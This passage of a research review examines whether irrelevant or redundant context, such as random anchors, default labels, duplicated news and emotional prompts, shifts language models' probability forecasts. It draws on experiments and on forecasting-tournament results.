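An index of 0 means the estimate is the same after both anchors. An index of 1 means the estimate changes by the same proportion as the anchors, and a negative index means it moves the opposite way. Suppose the true answer is 600, so the anchors are 900 and 400. A model that answers 630 after the high anchor and 580 after the low one has an index of ln(630/580) / ln(900/400), or about 0.10. Jhang had chosen 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

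These are the average indices when the model gave a single estimate, with 95% intervals in brackets. Jhang ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Random number | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.56) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.19) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) |
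| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 (−0.21 to 0.16) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 (−0.92 to 0.97) | −0.02 (−0.85 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.20 to 2.24) | −0.37 (−1.40 to 0.44) |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the desired behaviour. Their estimates moved almost halfway towards a number from a reliable source but hardly at all towards the same number from a random generator. The movement towards the reliable source matters because a model that already knows the answer has no reason to follow either number. In a preliminary check without an anchor, GPT-6.1 Sol knew 80% of the answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 knew 70%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew at least 80% at both effort settings. Gemini at high effort disregarded both sources on average, so its low index for random numbers may reflect knowledge of the answers more than an ability to recognise irrelevant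 numbers.

Qwen3-8B answered only 15% of the questions correctly in the preliminary check. Its average index for random numbers was close to 1, but the interval is wide enough to include zero.

Jhang warns that failing to find a significant effect does not establish equivalence. In the table, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini at low effort both average 0.04 for random numbers, but Gemini's interval excludes any pull above 0.19, while GPT-OSS-120B's extends from almost complete copying of the anchors to almost equally strong movement in the opposite direction. The intervals for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and for Gemini at high effort lie within 0.10 of zero, though Claude's only just does. That would satisfy an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10, but Jhang did not plan one, and the result would apply only to questions like these.

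The study mainly tested whether a different answer format reduces bias. In half of the prompts, the model gave five estimates with a weight for each, and Jhang took the weighted average. This did not help consistently. Qwen3-8B's index for random numbers fell from 0.95 to 0.34, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 0.04 to 0.20, though neither change was clearly larger than chance. In the five-estimate format, GPT-OSS-120B's interval for random numbers was 0.03 to 0.42, which excludes zero. Its index for a reliable source was 0.28, not much higher than the 0.20 for random numbers.

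### Random labels and disclosed outcomes

In another experiment, Jhang gave models 32 everyday choices between two options, such as software settings or insurance add-ons, and asked for the probability that one option was better for the person facing the choice. Some prompts labelled one option as the current arrangement or the preselected default, and stated that the label was random and that switching cost nothing. Others included a recommendation from an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances. Jhang compared the probability that an option was better when it had the label with the probability when the other option had it.

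With a single estimate, the random labels changed the average probability by less than 1.5 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at both settings. In several of these comparisons, the default label changed nothing. None of the preregistered tests of the labels found a significant effect. The adviser's recommendation changed the average by about 50 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 53 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the models did respond to some of the information in the prompt.

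The results for GPT-OSS-120B were again less certain. When the model gave a single estimate, the label for the current arrangement lowered its probabilities by 1.1 points (interval −7.6 to 5.5). In the five-estimate format, this label raised them by 4.0 points and the default label by 4.6. Both intervals excluded zero, but Jhang did not correct these descriptive results for the number of comparisons.

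The prompts in this experiment told the models that the labels were random, so the results show how models perform when clearly warned. A third experiment shows how much a warning can matter. The models estimated how likely an outcome was in an everyday situation. Other prompts disclosed that the outcome had happened and asked what probability the model would have given beforehand. When these prompts also told GPT-6.1 Sol to set the outcome aside, its average answer was 2.3 percentage points lower than its original forecast. Removing that instruction raised its average answer by 48 points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the instruction made a difference of only 4 points.

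### Two results for GPT-OSS-120B

Andrews and Sarkar found that an unrelated number significantly disturbed GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts, whereas Jhang found no significant effect on its single estimates. The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Andrews and Sarkar | Jhang's anchoring experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Probability of a future stock return | Factual quantity |
| Unrelated number | A phone battery at 70%, mentioned in passing | Output of a random-number generator, with a request to compare it with the answer |
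| Measure | How well 14 forecasts fit together | Difference between estimates after high and low numbers |
| Data | 7,000 answers per note | One estimate per condition for each of 50 questions |

Differences in the amount and quality of the data may be enough to explain the disagreement. If every stock forecast moved 4% of the way towards 70%, the arbitrage profit would be nearly nine times the baseline. Jhang's experiment could not realistically have detected a shift that small in this model, because a few extreme estimates can largely determine the average index. A single estimate that is too high by a factor of 1,000 moves the average over 50 questions by 0.17. Jhang's average of 0.04 matches the 4% in this example, but the interval around it is too wide for the match to mean much.

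Even with better data, the measures could disagree. A remark that pushed some forecasts up and others down could make the set incoherent while leaving the average pull towards the number near zero. The coffee remark raised incoherence but gave the forecasts no number to move towards. Jhang compared two prompts that both contained a number, so any effect common to both would have cancelled out.

Differences between the tasks might also matter. A model may have learned the length of a river, but it can't have learned tomorrow's stock return, and less confident models seem easier to anchor. Jhang also told the model that the number was random, while Andrews and Sarkar didn't tell it that the battery was irrelevant. But Jhang asked the model to compare the number with the answer, which drew attention to the number and could have made anchoring stronger. The researchers also used the model through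 different services, and Jhang could not see all of the hidden instructions or settings.

Running the stock questions with the battery at 10% in one version and 90% in the other would remove most of these differences. The gap between the two sets of forecasts would measure the effect of the number, and comparing both sets with the baseline would measure the effect of adding a remark.

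## Does earlier or surplus text change forecasts?

Extra news can change forecasts even when it favours neither outcome, at least in small models. Unrelated text earlier in the prompt changes models' answers to quizzes and political questionnaires, but few researchers have measured its effect on probability forecasts.

Whether extra text should change a forecast depends on what it adds. Suppose the question is whether an airline will go bankrupt this year:

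| Added text | Example | Should the forecast change? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | An earlier conversation about a recipe | No |
| Redundant | A fifth article based on the same press release as the first four | Hardly at all |
| Informative | A report that the airline has missed a debt payment | Yes |

Redundant text is on topic but irrelevant by the earlier definition, because K already includes its information. Suppose the airline has a 20% chance of going bankrupt, and a report of a missed payment is twice as likely to appear if the airline is going to go bankrupt than if it isn't. One report should raise the forecast to 33%. Five independent pieces of equally strong evidence would raise it to 89%, but five articles repeating one report justify little more than 33%.

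### Unrelated text before the question

*The Illusion of Robustness* placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each benchmark question. On one multiple-choice test, this lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points overall. On the tenth of questions most affected, accuracy fell by an average of 26.2 points after correcting for sampling noise. The corresponding fall for GPT-5.5 was 10.0 points.

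The study averaged each question's results over ten passages before measuring the change. If one passage helped on a question and another hurt, the effects cancelled, so a single passage may matter more than these figures suggest. The affected questions also differed between models, with an average correlation of zero on that test. All the models used little or no reasoning, and more reasoning partly reduced the instability.

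Unrelated text can also change the political opinions that language models express. *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs* (D'Avenia and Basile, 2025) tested this by putting the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article before each statement in a political questionnaire. The questionnaire's economic scale runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right). A paragraph about tables moved a small Llama model 1.2 points to the right, compared with 5.3 points for a paragraph about Donald Trump. Given a paragraph about sinks, the model wrote one answer as if it were a sink. Paragraphs about objects had little effect on the Mistral models in the study.

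In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) added between one and 15 irrelevant statements to each school mathematics problem. On five-step problems, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% with one irrelevant statement to 19% with 15 for Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The accuracy of final answers fell less. These statements were harder to ignore than unrelated text such as a recipe would be, because they gave quantities like the ones the problem needed, such as the number of supermarkets on another campus.

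In an early study, *Analyzing the Role of Context in Forecasting with Large Language Models*, Mutschlechner and Jatowt (2025) asked three models yes-or-no questions from Metaculus with and without two worked examples about other events. Adding the examples lowered accuracy from 68% to 67% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 63% to 59% for Alpaca-7B and from 61% to 57% for Llama 2 13B. Llama 2's drop amounts to about six of 154 questions. The worked examples also aren't completely irrelevant, since they show how to approach a question.

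### Earlier debates and reading

An assistant may get a new question after hours of unrelated work. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views before and after four activities. In two, another model argued against the tested model's position, either in a debate or by using a set persuasion technique for ten rounds. In the other two, the tested model read long political texts or researched political topics online, and nobody tried to persuade it.

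The researchers measured views in three ways:

- a choice between two opposing statements
- agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100
- an action, such as choosing a restaurant, which another model judged for the opinion it implied

These are the percentages of choices between statements that switched:

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
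| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |

Persuasion seems to change more answers than reading does, but the two were tested on different questions. The debates and persuasion covered moral dilemmas and whether to help with unsafe requests, while the reading and research covered political issues such as gun control. Actions also changed, in 18% to 43% of cases after debate or persuasion and in 8% to 26% after reading or research.

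None of these measures is the probability of an event. The agreement scale, on which GPT-5 moved 29 points after debates, resembles a probability scale but measures strength of opinion. If a model gives a statement about gun control a score of 80, no later event could show whether that score was too high.

Some of the switches may also be sampling noise, because the percentages are not corrected for it. GPT-5 switched 13.5% of its answers after reading, but many of those switches must have cancelled each other out, because its share of conservative answers moved by only 7.2 points after conservative texts and 1.4 points after progressive ones.

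The reading was relevant to the questions, since a political book may contain good arguments. To see whether specific passages caused the changes, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 switched 90% of its answers whether it read the full text or a version with 200 of these sentences removed. The results for progressive texts were less consistent. The researchers conclude that the text's general slant mattered more than its specific information, although the remaining sentences could still have contained relevant arguments.

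### News that should add little

In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested three forecasting systems built on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each system searched an archive of 17.4 million news articles, summarised the most relevant ones and took the median of five forecasts. The 500 questions had known outcomes, and the systems could use only articles collected before the forecast date. The study mainly examines fabricated articles, which moved the forecasts easily, but its control experiments also measure the effect of ordinary and balanced news.

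In one control, the researchers added five machine-written articles that gave equal weight to both outcomes:

| Forecaster | Brier score without news | With retrieved news | With five balanced articles added | Rise in average forecast from the added articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.272 | 3.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, told to rely on base rates | Not reported | 0.184 | 0.227 | 7.0 points |
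| Hermes 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.226 | 0.252 | 2.9 points |

The first system's forecasts moved up or down by an average of 6 points when it was run twice on the same questions. Noise of that size would typically shift the average forecast over 500 questions by only about 0.3 points, so it doesn't explain the rises in the last column.

However, the balanced articles weren't purely redundant. One article addressed whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent, and it reported that US regulators had demanded the company's financial records. A forecaster who believed this might reasonably raise the probability of insolvency. Repeating an article the model already had would be a cleaner test of redundant text.

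Retrieved news made the Qwen model's forecasts less accurate, mainly by raising them. Only 15% of the events happened, but the average forecast rose from 33% without news to 49% with it. The squared gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened rose from 0.032 to 0.116, which accounts for 0.083 of the 0.091 increase in the Brier score. The news slightly improved the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. With news, the model gave a randomly chosen event that happened a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't 72% of the time, up from 71% without news.

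Forecasts also rose with the number of articles the search found, from an average of 20% with none to 46% with three to five. Part of this rise may be justified, because likely events may attract more coverage. The experiment with added articles is stronger evidence that coverage itself raises the models' forecasts.

Researchers can also test the effect of redundant news by giving models a market price, which already reflects much of what traders have read. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, had models forecast the prices of 111 Polymarket bets about Ukraine up to a week ahead. Every prompt included the current price, and some added English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments.

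On bets about territory, this extra material shifted forecasts toward Russian gains by 0.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash (not statistically significant), 1.4 for GPT-5 mini and 2.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Forecasts that used only the price data and chart were more accurate than those that used everything. On bets about diplomacy, the extra material did no harm.

When the material raised a territorial forecast, the change was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. Khandoga and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from chance, but that baseline may be too low. Only three of the 65 territorial events happened, so prices probably fell more often than they rose, and random increases would then have been wrong more than half the time too. The average shifts are better evidence of a problem than the error rate.

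### How news can mislead

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four larger models 150 questions from prediction markets, with and without ten news snippets. There were 25 questions in each category. These are the percentages of correct yes-or-no answers, averaged over the models:

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
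| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| All | 64 | 62 |

The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Only GPT-5 improved overall, from 63% to 66%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 each got slightly worse. Each category has so few questions that a single one changes a model's score in that category by 4 points, so the differences between categories are uncertain.

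The study's Brier scores are harder to interpret. Without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. At that accuracy, the score could be at most 0.34 (0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1) if every probability was on the same side of 50% as the model's answer. The prompt asked for an answer and a "confidence", which could mean confidence in that answer or the probability of "yes", so the scoring may have mixed the two.

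Karkar and Chopra read the models' explanations and found three common errors:

| Error | Question | What changed after the news |
|---|---|---|
| Recent news outweighed older evidence | Will the S&P 500 share index be above 6,050 on 13 June? | Headlines about record highs changed a correct "no" to "yes" |
| Rumours counted as facts | Will US tariffs on China exceed 150% by the end of June? | Reports of a likely rise changed a correct "no" to "yes" |
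| A term changed its meaning | Will MATS applications open in March? | Articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show replaced the academic programme of the same name |

The trucking case is a clear failure to ignore unrelated articles. The other two cases are less clear, because the headlines were relevant and a forecast can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. In the share index example, the stated probability moved from 0.34 to 0.54, and one outcome can't show which forecast was better.

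News often helps, though. In Mutschlechner and Jatowt's tests, adding summaries of three articles to the background raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points. The benefit for GPT-3.5 Turbo was modest, since its best score, 68%, was only 4 points higher than it would have got by answering "no" to every question.

### Do models respond to real evidence?

A model that ignored all news would avoid these errors, but its forecasts would soon be out of date. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested whether models fail to update on new information. They collected 1,613 pairs, each consisting of a Metaculus question and a related news item, and compared how models and human forecasters changed their forecasts.

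The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The best one matched the direction of the human change (up, down or none) only 35% of the time. Asking directly whether the news should raise or lower the forecast increased agreement to as much as 49%. Yuan and colleagues also found that the models' changes were generally too small.

The answer format may explain some of this. The models forecast on a scale from 1 to 10, where each step is worth about 10 percentage points, so they couldn't express the study's example of a reasonable update, from 60% to 65%. The human forecasters may also have been reacting to other news.

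The models matched the direction of people's forecast changes less often when they saw every earlier news item as well as the latest one. Agreement fell from 35% to 32% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 34% to 30% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the researchers asked the Qwen model directly for the direction, it wrongly answered "up" in 278 cases where people hadn't changed their forecast, compared with 221 when it saw only the latest item. The same model can therefore react too little to new evidence and too much to accumulated old news. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a running probability and a structured summary of the evidence as it searches.

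Removing evidence is another way to measure sensitivity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. In 460 of 1,303 cases, an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model changed the probability it stated for its answer by more than 5 points. In 107 of those cases, its written reasoning changed no more than it would between repeated answers to the same prompt, so the reasoning is an unreliable guide to which articles mattered.

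Not all 460 changes show a response to evidence. The researchers averaged three answers per prompt. If single answers had a standard deviation of 5 points, noise alone would make two such averages differ by more than 5 points about 22% of the time. The model can also respond to an article without weighing it properly. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article instead, the model followed it on 84% of questions.

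A test of both properties could use the airline example. The tester would ask for a forecast with no report of a missed payment, with one report, and with five copies of it:

| Prompt | Correct forecast | Model that ignores news | Model that counts every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One report | 33% | 20% | 33% |
| Five copies of the report | 33% | 20% | 89% |

The model that ignores news passes the invariance test, which compares the last two rows, but fails the sensitivity test, which compares the first two. With real news, the tester wouldn't know that 33% was the right answer, but could still check that the first report raised the forecast and that the copies didn't change it further.

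## What do forecasting tournaments show about stability?

Tournament results suggest that the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as top human forecasters. These results provide little evidence about stability, because each system normally answers a question in only one setting. An experiment that tested models on tournament questions using 38 different prompts provides more useful evidence. Prompts that added no evidence barely changed average accuracy, but the published figures imply that many individual forecasts moved by several percentage points.

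### The current standings

Metaculus runs a series of live tournaments called FutureEval, in which bots forecast events that haven't happened yet. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, answer some of the same questions. Metaculus compares them with a team of ten bots, using a head-to-head score for each question:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

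Both probabilities are the teams' forecasts for the actual outcome. If the bots gave that outcome 60% and the professionals gave it 50%, the bots score 18 points. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team.

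| Season | Bot team's average score | Professionals significantly better? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap between the teams of only 0.26 points, equivalent to giving the actual outcome 49.9% instead of 50%. The p-value of 0.935 doesn't establish that the teams are equally good. If Metaculus used the same kind of test as in spring, the gap and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −6.6 to 6.0 points. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

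These results are more recent than the review *AI Forecasting in 2026*, published in May 2026. The review found that claims that AI forecasters equal the best humans had not been tested enough. At that time, the professionals had won all four seasons with published results.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only yes-or-no questions and scores forecasts with a Brier score adjusted for each question's difficulty. Software generates half of the questions from data such as temperatures and share prices. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI,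 had a one-sided p-value of 0.41.

The human benchmark is weaker here than in FutureEval because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Most of these systems are specialised, and Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them. Ordinary chatbot users are therefore not using the top-ranked systems.

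### What a ranking compares

A tournament ranks whole systems, each of which combines one or more models with a prompt, a way of searching for news and a rule for merging several answers. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the winner that season gathered material from several research services, made repeated forecasts and combined them. Makers could also change their bots during the season. A bot's rank doesn't show whether an irrelevant remark, such as one about a phone battery, would have changed its forecasts.

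FutureEval's scores are also poorly suited to detecting such changes. Suppose stray text moved a perfect forecast up or down by 5 percentage points at random. The expected head-to-head score would fall by about 0.5 points for an event with a 50% chance and by 1.6 points for one with a 10% chance. Both drops are smaller than the margin of error in the summer result, which was about 6 points.

Some instability wouldn't affect the ranking. Bots are ranked by peer scores, which compare each bot with the others on the same question. If a line in a shared prompt changed every bot's probability for the actual outcome by the same proportion, their peer scores would stay the same.

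Two forecasters can have similar average scores and still disagree on individual questions. In spring, the 95% interval for the bot team's score ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions, which implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 60% would score about 18 points higher than one who gave it 50%. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of the others by larger margins, so the average was close to zero.

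On ForecastBench's market questions, a program could be both stable and accurate by repeating the market price it was shown, since irrelevant context would not change its answer. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. But this method requires a market price, which a person asking about their own thesis or flood risk doesn't have.

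It isn't clear how much the leading systems rely on market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* complains that nobody has explored whether these systems forecast independently or just aggregate those prices. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. Good Judgment sells human superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but researchers could test for copying by withholding the prices.

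### Tournament bots that share a prompt

Metaculus enters its own bots, and these come closer to a controlled experiment. It ran 65 in spring 2026 and left them unchanged all season. Nearly all used the job-interview prompt described at the start of this report. Each bot searched for news, answered the prompt five times and submitted a combined forecast.

Averaging the five answers reduces sampling noise, and the spread among them would show how large that noise is. But all five share the same prompt, so any shift caused by the job interview would affect every answer, and averaging would not remove it.

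Most comparisons among these bots change the model or its settings. In eight pairs of bots, the same model ran at standard and at higher reasoning effort, and the higher-effort bot scored better every time. GPT-5.1's average peer score rose from 4.6 to 11.3, so a result for "GPT-5.1" applies to one particular configuration of the model.

Eleven other bots used the model DeepSeek-R1 with different search setups, so their prompts contained different news. The two best setups scored 3.47 and 3.23, with wide margins of error. *FutureEval Spring Results* concludes that no search provider is clearly better than another. The bots' forecasts may still have differed on many questions, which would be reasonable because news is relevant context.

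One comparison was between a standard prompt and one that Metaculus had used software to optimise for GPT-4.1. Metaculus scored candidate prompts by how well their forecasts matched its community's. Wilson notes that this measure penalises a bot for being more accurate than the community, and that each candidate was run only once per question. The optimised prompt beat the standard one in that test, but in the live tournament in autumn 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question against the standard prompt's 4.71, over about 350 questions.

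*AI Forecasting in 2026*, which reports these figures, gives no margin of error for the difference. Individual bots' averages in spring 2026 had margins of about 2 to 4 points over roughly 300 questions, so a gap of 2 points could be chance. The optimised prompt was also a new set of instructions, a bigger change than adding an irrelevant remark to the old prompt. Comparing the two bots' forecasts question by question would at least show how much new instructions change GPT-4.1's forecasts, whichever prompt is more accurate.

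### Thirty-eight prompts on 100 questions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers, 2025) reports the main experiment that varied prompts on tournament questions. The experiment used 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that were due to resolve in December 2024, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered them. The four models' training data ended in July 2024 or earlier, so they couldn't have learned the outcomes.

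The control prompt contained only the question and a request for a percentage. Each of the other 37 prompts added or changed one thing. Some included instructions on how to reason, such as starting from how often similar events had happened, and others were meant to motivate the model. The researchers set the temperature to zero and asked each model for one forecast per question and prompt. For each model and question, they then subtracted the control forecast's squared error from that of each of the other forecasts.

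Four of the prompts gave the model no evidence about the event and no method for forecasting it, which makes them useful for studying irrelevant context. They were an emotional appeal, a claim of high personal stakes, the offer of a tip and a short instruction to act as a superforecaster. The table compares them with the two instructions that significantly reduced accuracy. A positive change in the Brier score means accuracy got worse.

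| Prompt | Estimated change in Brier score | Standard deviation of the change | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Superforecaster role | −0.001 | 0.114 | 45.3% | 17.1 points |
| Emotional appeal | +0.004 | 0.091 | 46.1% | 13.4 points |
| High personal stakes | +0.004 | 0.092 | 45.1% | 14.2 points |
| Offer of a tip | +0.006 | 0.137 | 45.8% | 16.0 points |
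| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 0.172 | 47.6% | 19.9 points |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 0.153 | 47.0% | 17.5 points |

The estimated changes come from a statistical model that allows for differences between questions and between models. The standard deviations come from a simpler analysis that pools all the forecasts, about 360 to 390 for each prompt.

None of the four prompts had a significant effect on accuracy. The estimates have a standard error of about 0.0055, so the 95% interval for the tip runs from roughly −0.005 to 0.017. That rules out a large effect but not a meaningful one, since the Brier scores of GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench were only 0.02 apart in October 2025.

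The two prompts that reduced accuracy had p-values below 0.001, even after correction for the number of tests. One encouraged the model to use Bayesian reasoning, and the other had it propose answers, evaluate them and select one. The average Brier score in the study was about 0.22, so a rise of 0.03 makes the score about 14% worse.

An instruction to reason differently is supposed to change how the model reaches its forecast, so these results aren't failures of invariance. The new procedure made the forecasts worse, which shows that the experiment could detect large effects from a prompt.

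More extreme forecasts alone don't explain the harm either. Telling the model to reason step by step moved its forecasts almost as far from 50% as the propose-and-select instruction did (17.2 points on average), but the Brier score improved slightly (−0.011, not significant). Giving the model the superforecaster role put its forecasts at a similar average distance from 50% and had almost no effect on accuracy.

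No prompt significantly improved accuracy in the main analysis. Three did in the simpler analysis, including two that asked how often similar events happen. But the simpler analysis treats four models' answers to the same question as independent, which makes chance differences look more convincing than they are.

### The second study

Schoenegger and colleagues then tested 18 longer prompts on the same questions. They made these by combining instructions that had looked promising, using prompt-writing tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and adapting prompts from other forecasting research. They also added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, at a temperature of 1.

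Only one prompt had a significant effect, and it made forecasts worse by 0.023. Under this prompt, which human superforecasters wrote, the model had to state the odds of the event, think of two or three related statements, give new odds assuming each was true, and then settle on a final answer. A longer version of the superforecaster role changed the score by −0.002.

Instructions could change the average forecast, though. On the same forecasting questions, the superforecasters' prompt produced an average of 50.0%, while a prompt that combined two questions about the frequency of similar events produced an average of 38.4%.

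Prompts with "Bayesian" in their descriptive titles also significantly underperformed in both rounds of Metaculus's own prompt tests, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, which cautions that the sample was small.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models given the same news articles forecast less accurately with a narrative prompt, which set the forecast in a fictional story, than with a direct one. The story added no evidence about the event, but it changed the task, since a model may choose an ending because it suits the story. As with the cautious underwriter, the drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model's own estimate changed.

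### How far did individual forecasts move?

The small changes in accuracy don't show that tips and emotional appeals leave forecasts unchanged, because shifts that improve accuracy can cancel out shifts that reduce it. In the earlier example of 400 events, half of the forecasts moved by 40 points and the Brier score stayed the same.

The published figures show that something like this must have happened. With the superforecaster role, the average forecast was the same as the control's to a tenth of a point, but the average distance from 50% rose from 13.4 to 17.1 points. A forecast's distance from 50% can't change by more than the forecast does, so the forecasts must have differed from the control's by at least 3.7 points on average, apart from a small allowance for missing answers. For the tip, the minimum is 2.6 points.

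The emotional appeal left that distance unchanged, but the spread of the changes in squared error gives another lower limit. If a forecast moves from p to p + d and the outcome is y, its squared error changes by

(p + d − y)² − (p − y)² = d × [(p − y) + (p + d − y)]

Each term in the square brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the change can be at most twice as large as the shift. With the emotional appeal, the standard deviation of the changes was 0.091, so the root mean square shift was at least half that, or 4.5 points. The root mean square gives extra weight to large shifts. The same calculation gives a minimum of 5.7 points for the superforecaster role and 6.8 for the tip.

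The true shifts were probably larger, since the limit is calculated as if every forecast were almost completely wrong. Given the errors these models actually made, the standard deviations correspond to typical shifts of roughly 10 points for the emotional appeal and 15 for the tip, assuming that the size of a shift was unrelated to the size of the error.

Accuracy tests could easily miss movements of that size. Given the standard error, the main analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.015 in the Brier score, before correcting for the number of tests. By the earlier arithmetic for random shifts, every forecast would have to move by about 12 points to change the score that much.

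### Noise or context?

The added text may not have caused all of this movement. A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers, and the researchers ran each prompt only once per question, so they couldn't measure how much the control forecasts would have varied between runs.

The other prompts give a rough indication of the size of the sampling noise. With a warning against overconfidence, the standard deviation of the changes was only 0.070, which includes both noise and any effect of the warning. If noise was about as large under every prompt, it can't explain the standard deviations of 0.137 for the tip or 0.114 for the superforecaster role, though it might explain a good part of the 0.091 for the emotional appeal.

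Another prompt only told the model to repeat the question before answering, and its standard deviation was 0.097. The emotional appeal and the claim of high stakes disturbed forecasts no more than this prompt did. As with the paraphrases in medical questions, this suggests that the models were reacting more to a change in the prompt than to its emotional content, though the added text should have made no difference.

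The tip and the superforecaster role appear to have had a further effect. They may have led the models to write out more reasoning before answering. That would fit with the results for the role, where the forecasts were almost the same distance from 50% as under the step-by-step instruction. This is a guess, but anyone with the models' full answers could check it by comparing their lengths.

### What the individual forecasts would show

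A reanalysis of the individual forecasts could replace these limits with direct measurements. For each model and question, it would subtract the control forecast from the forecast with the tip, the role or the emotional appeal. The results would show:

- the average shift in each direction and the average size of the shifts
- whether a few questions produced most of the movement
- whether the same prompt moved the four models in the same direction
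- how often a forecast crossed a level that matters for a decision, such as the 20% in the flood insurance example
- whether the shifts were larger than those caused by repeating the question

The reanalysis still couldn't separate context shifts from sampling noise on individual questions, because each question has only one answer per prompt. Separating them would require running the control prompt and the other four several times on each question. The first questions to repeat would be those with large shifts in the existing data.

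All six models in the two studies date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. *FutureEval Spring Results* mentions other Metaculus research in which prompt engineering made less difference with stronger models. That finding concerns accuracy, however, and the results from the 2024 models show that a steady average score can reveal little about individual forecasts.

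## Why does irrelevant context have an effect, and what reduces it?

A language model's answer depends on every token in the prompt, including the irrelevant ones. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head assigns a weight to every token available to it, usually with an exponential formula like the one that turns token scores into probabilities. This formula can produce tiny weights, but not weights of exactly zero. Later steps can cancel an irrelevant token's contribution, but this is rarely necessary for predicting ordinary training text, because the earlier parts of a document usually help to predict the later ones.

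### Tracing an anchor inside a model

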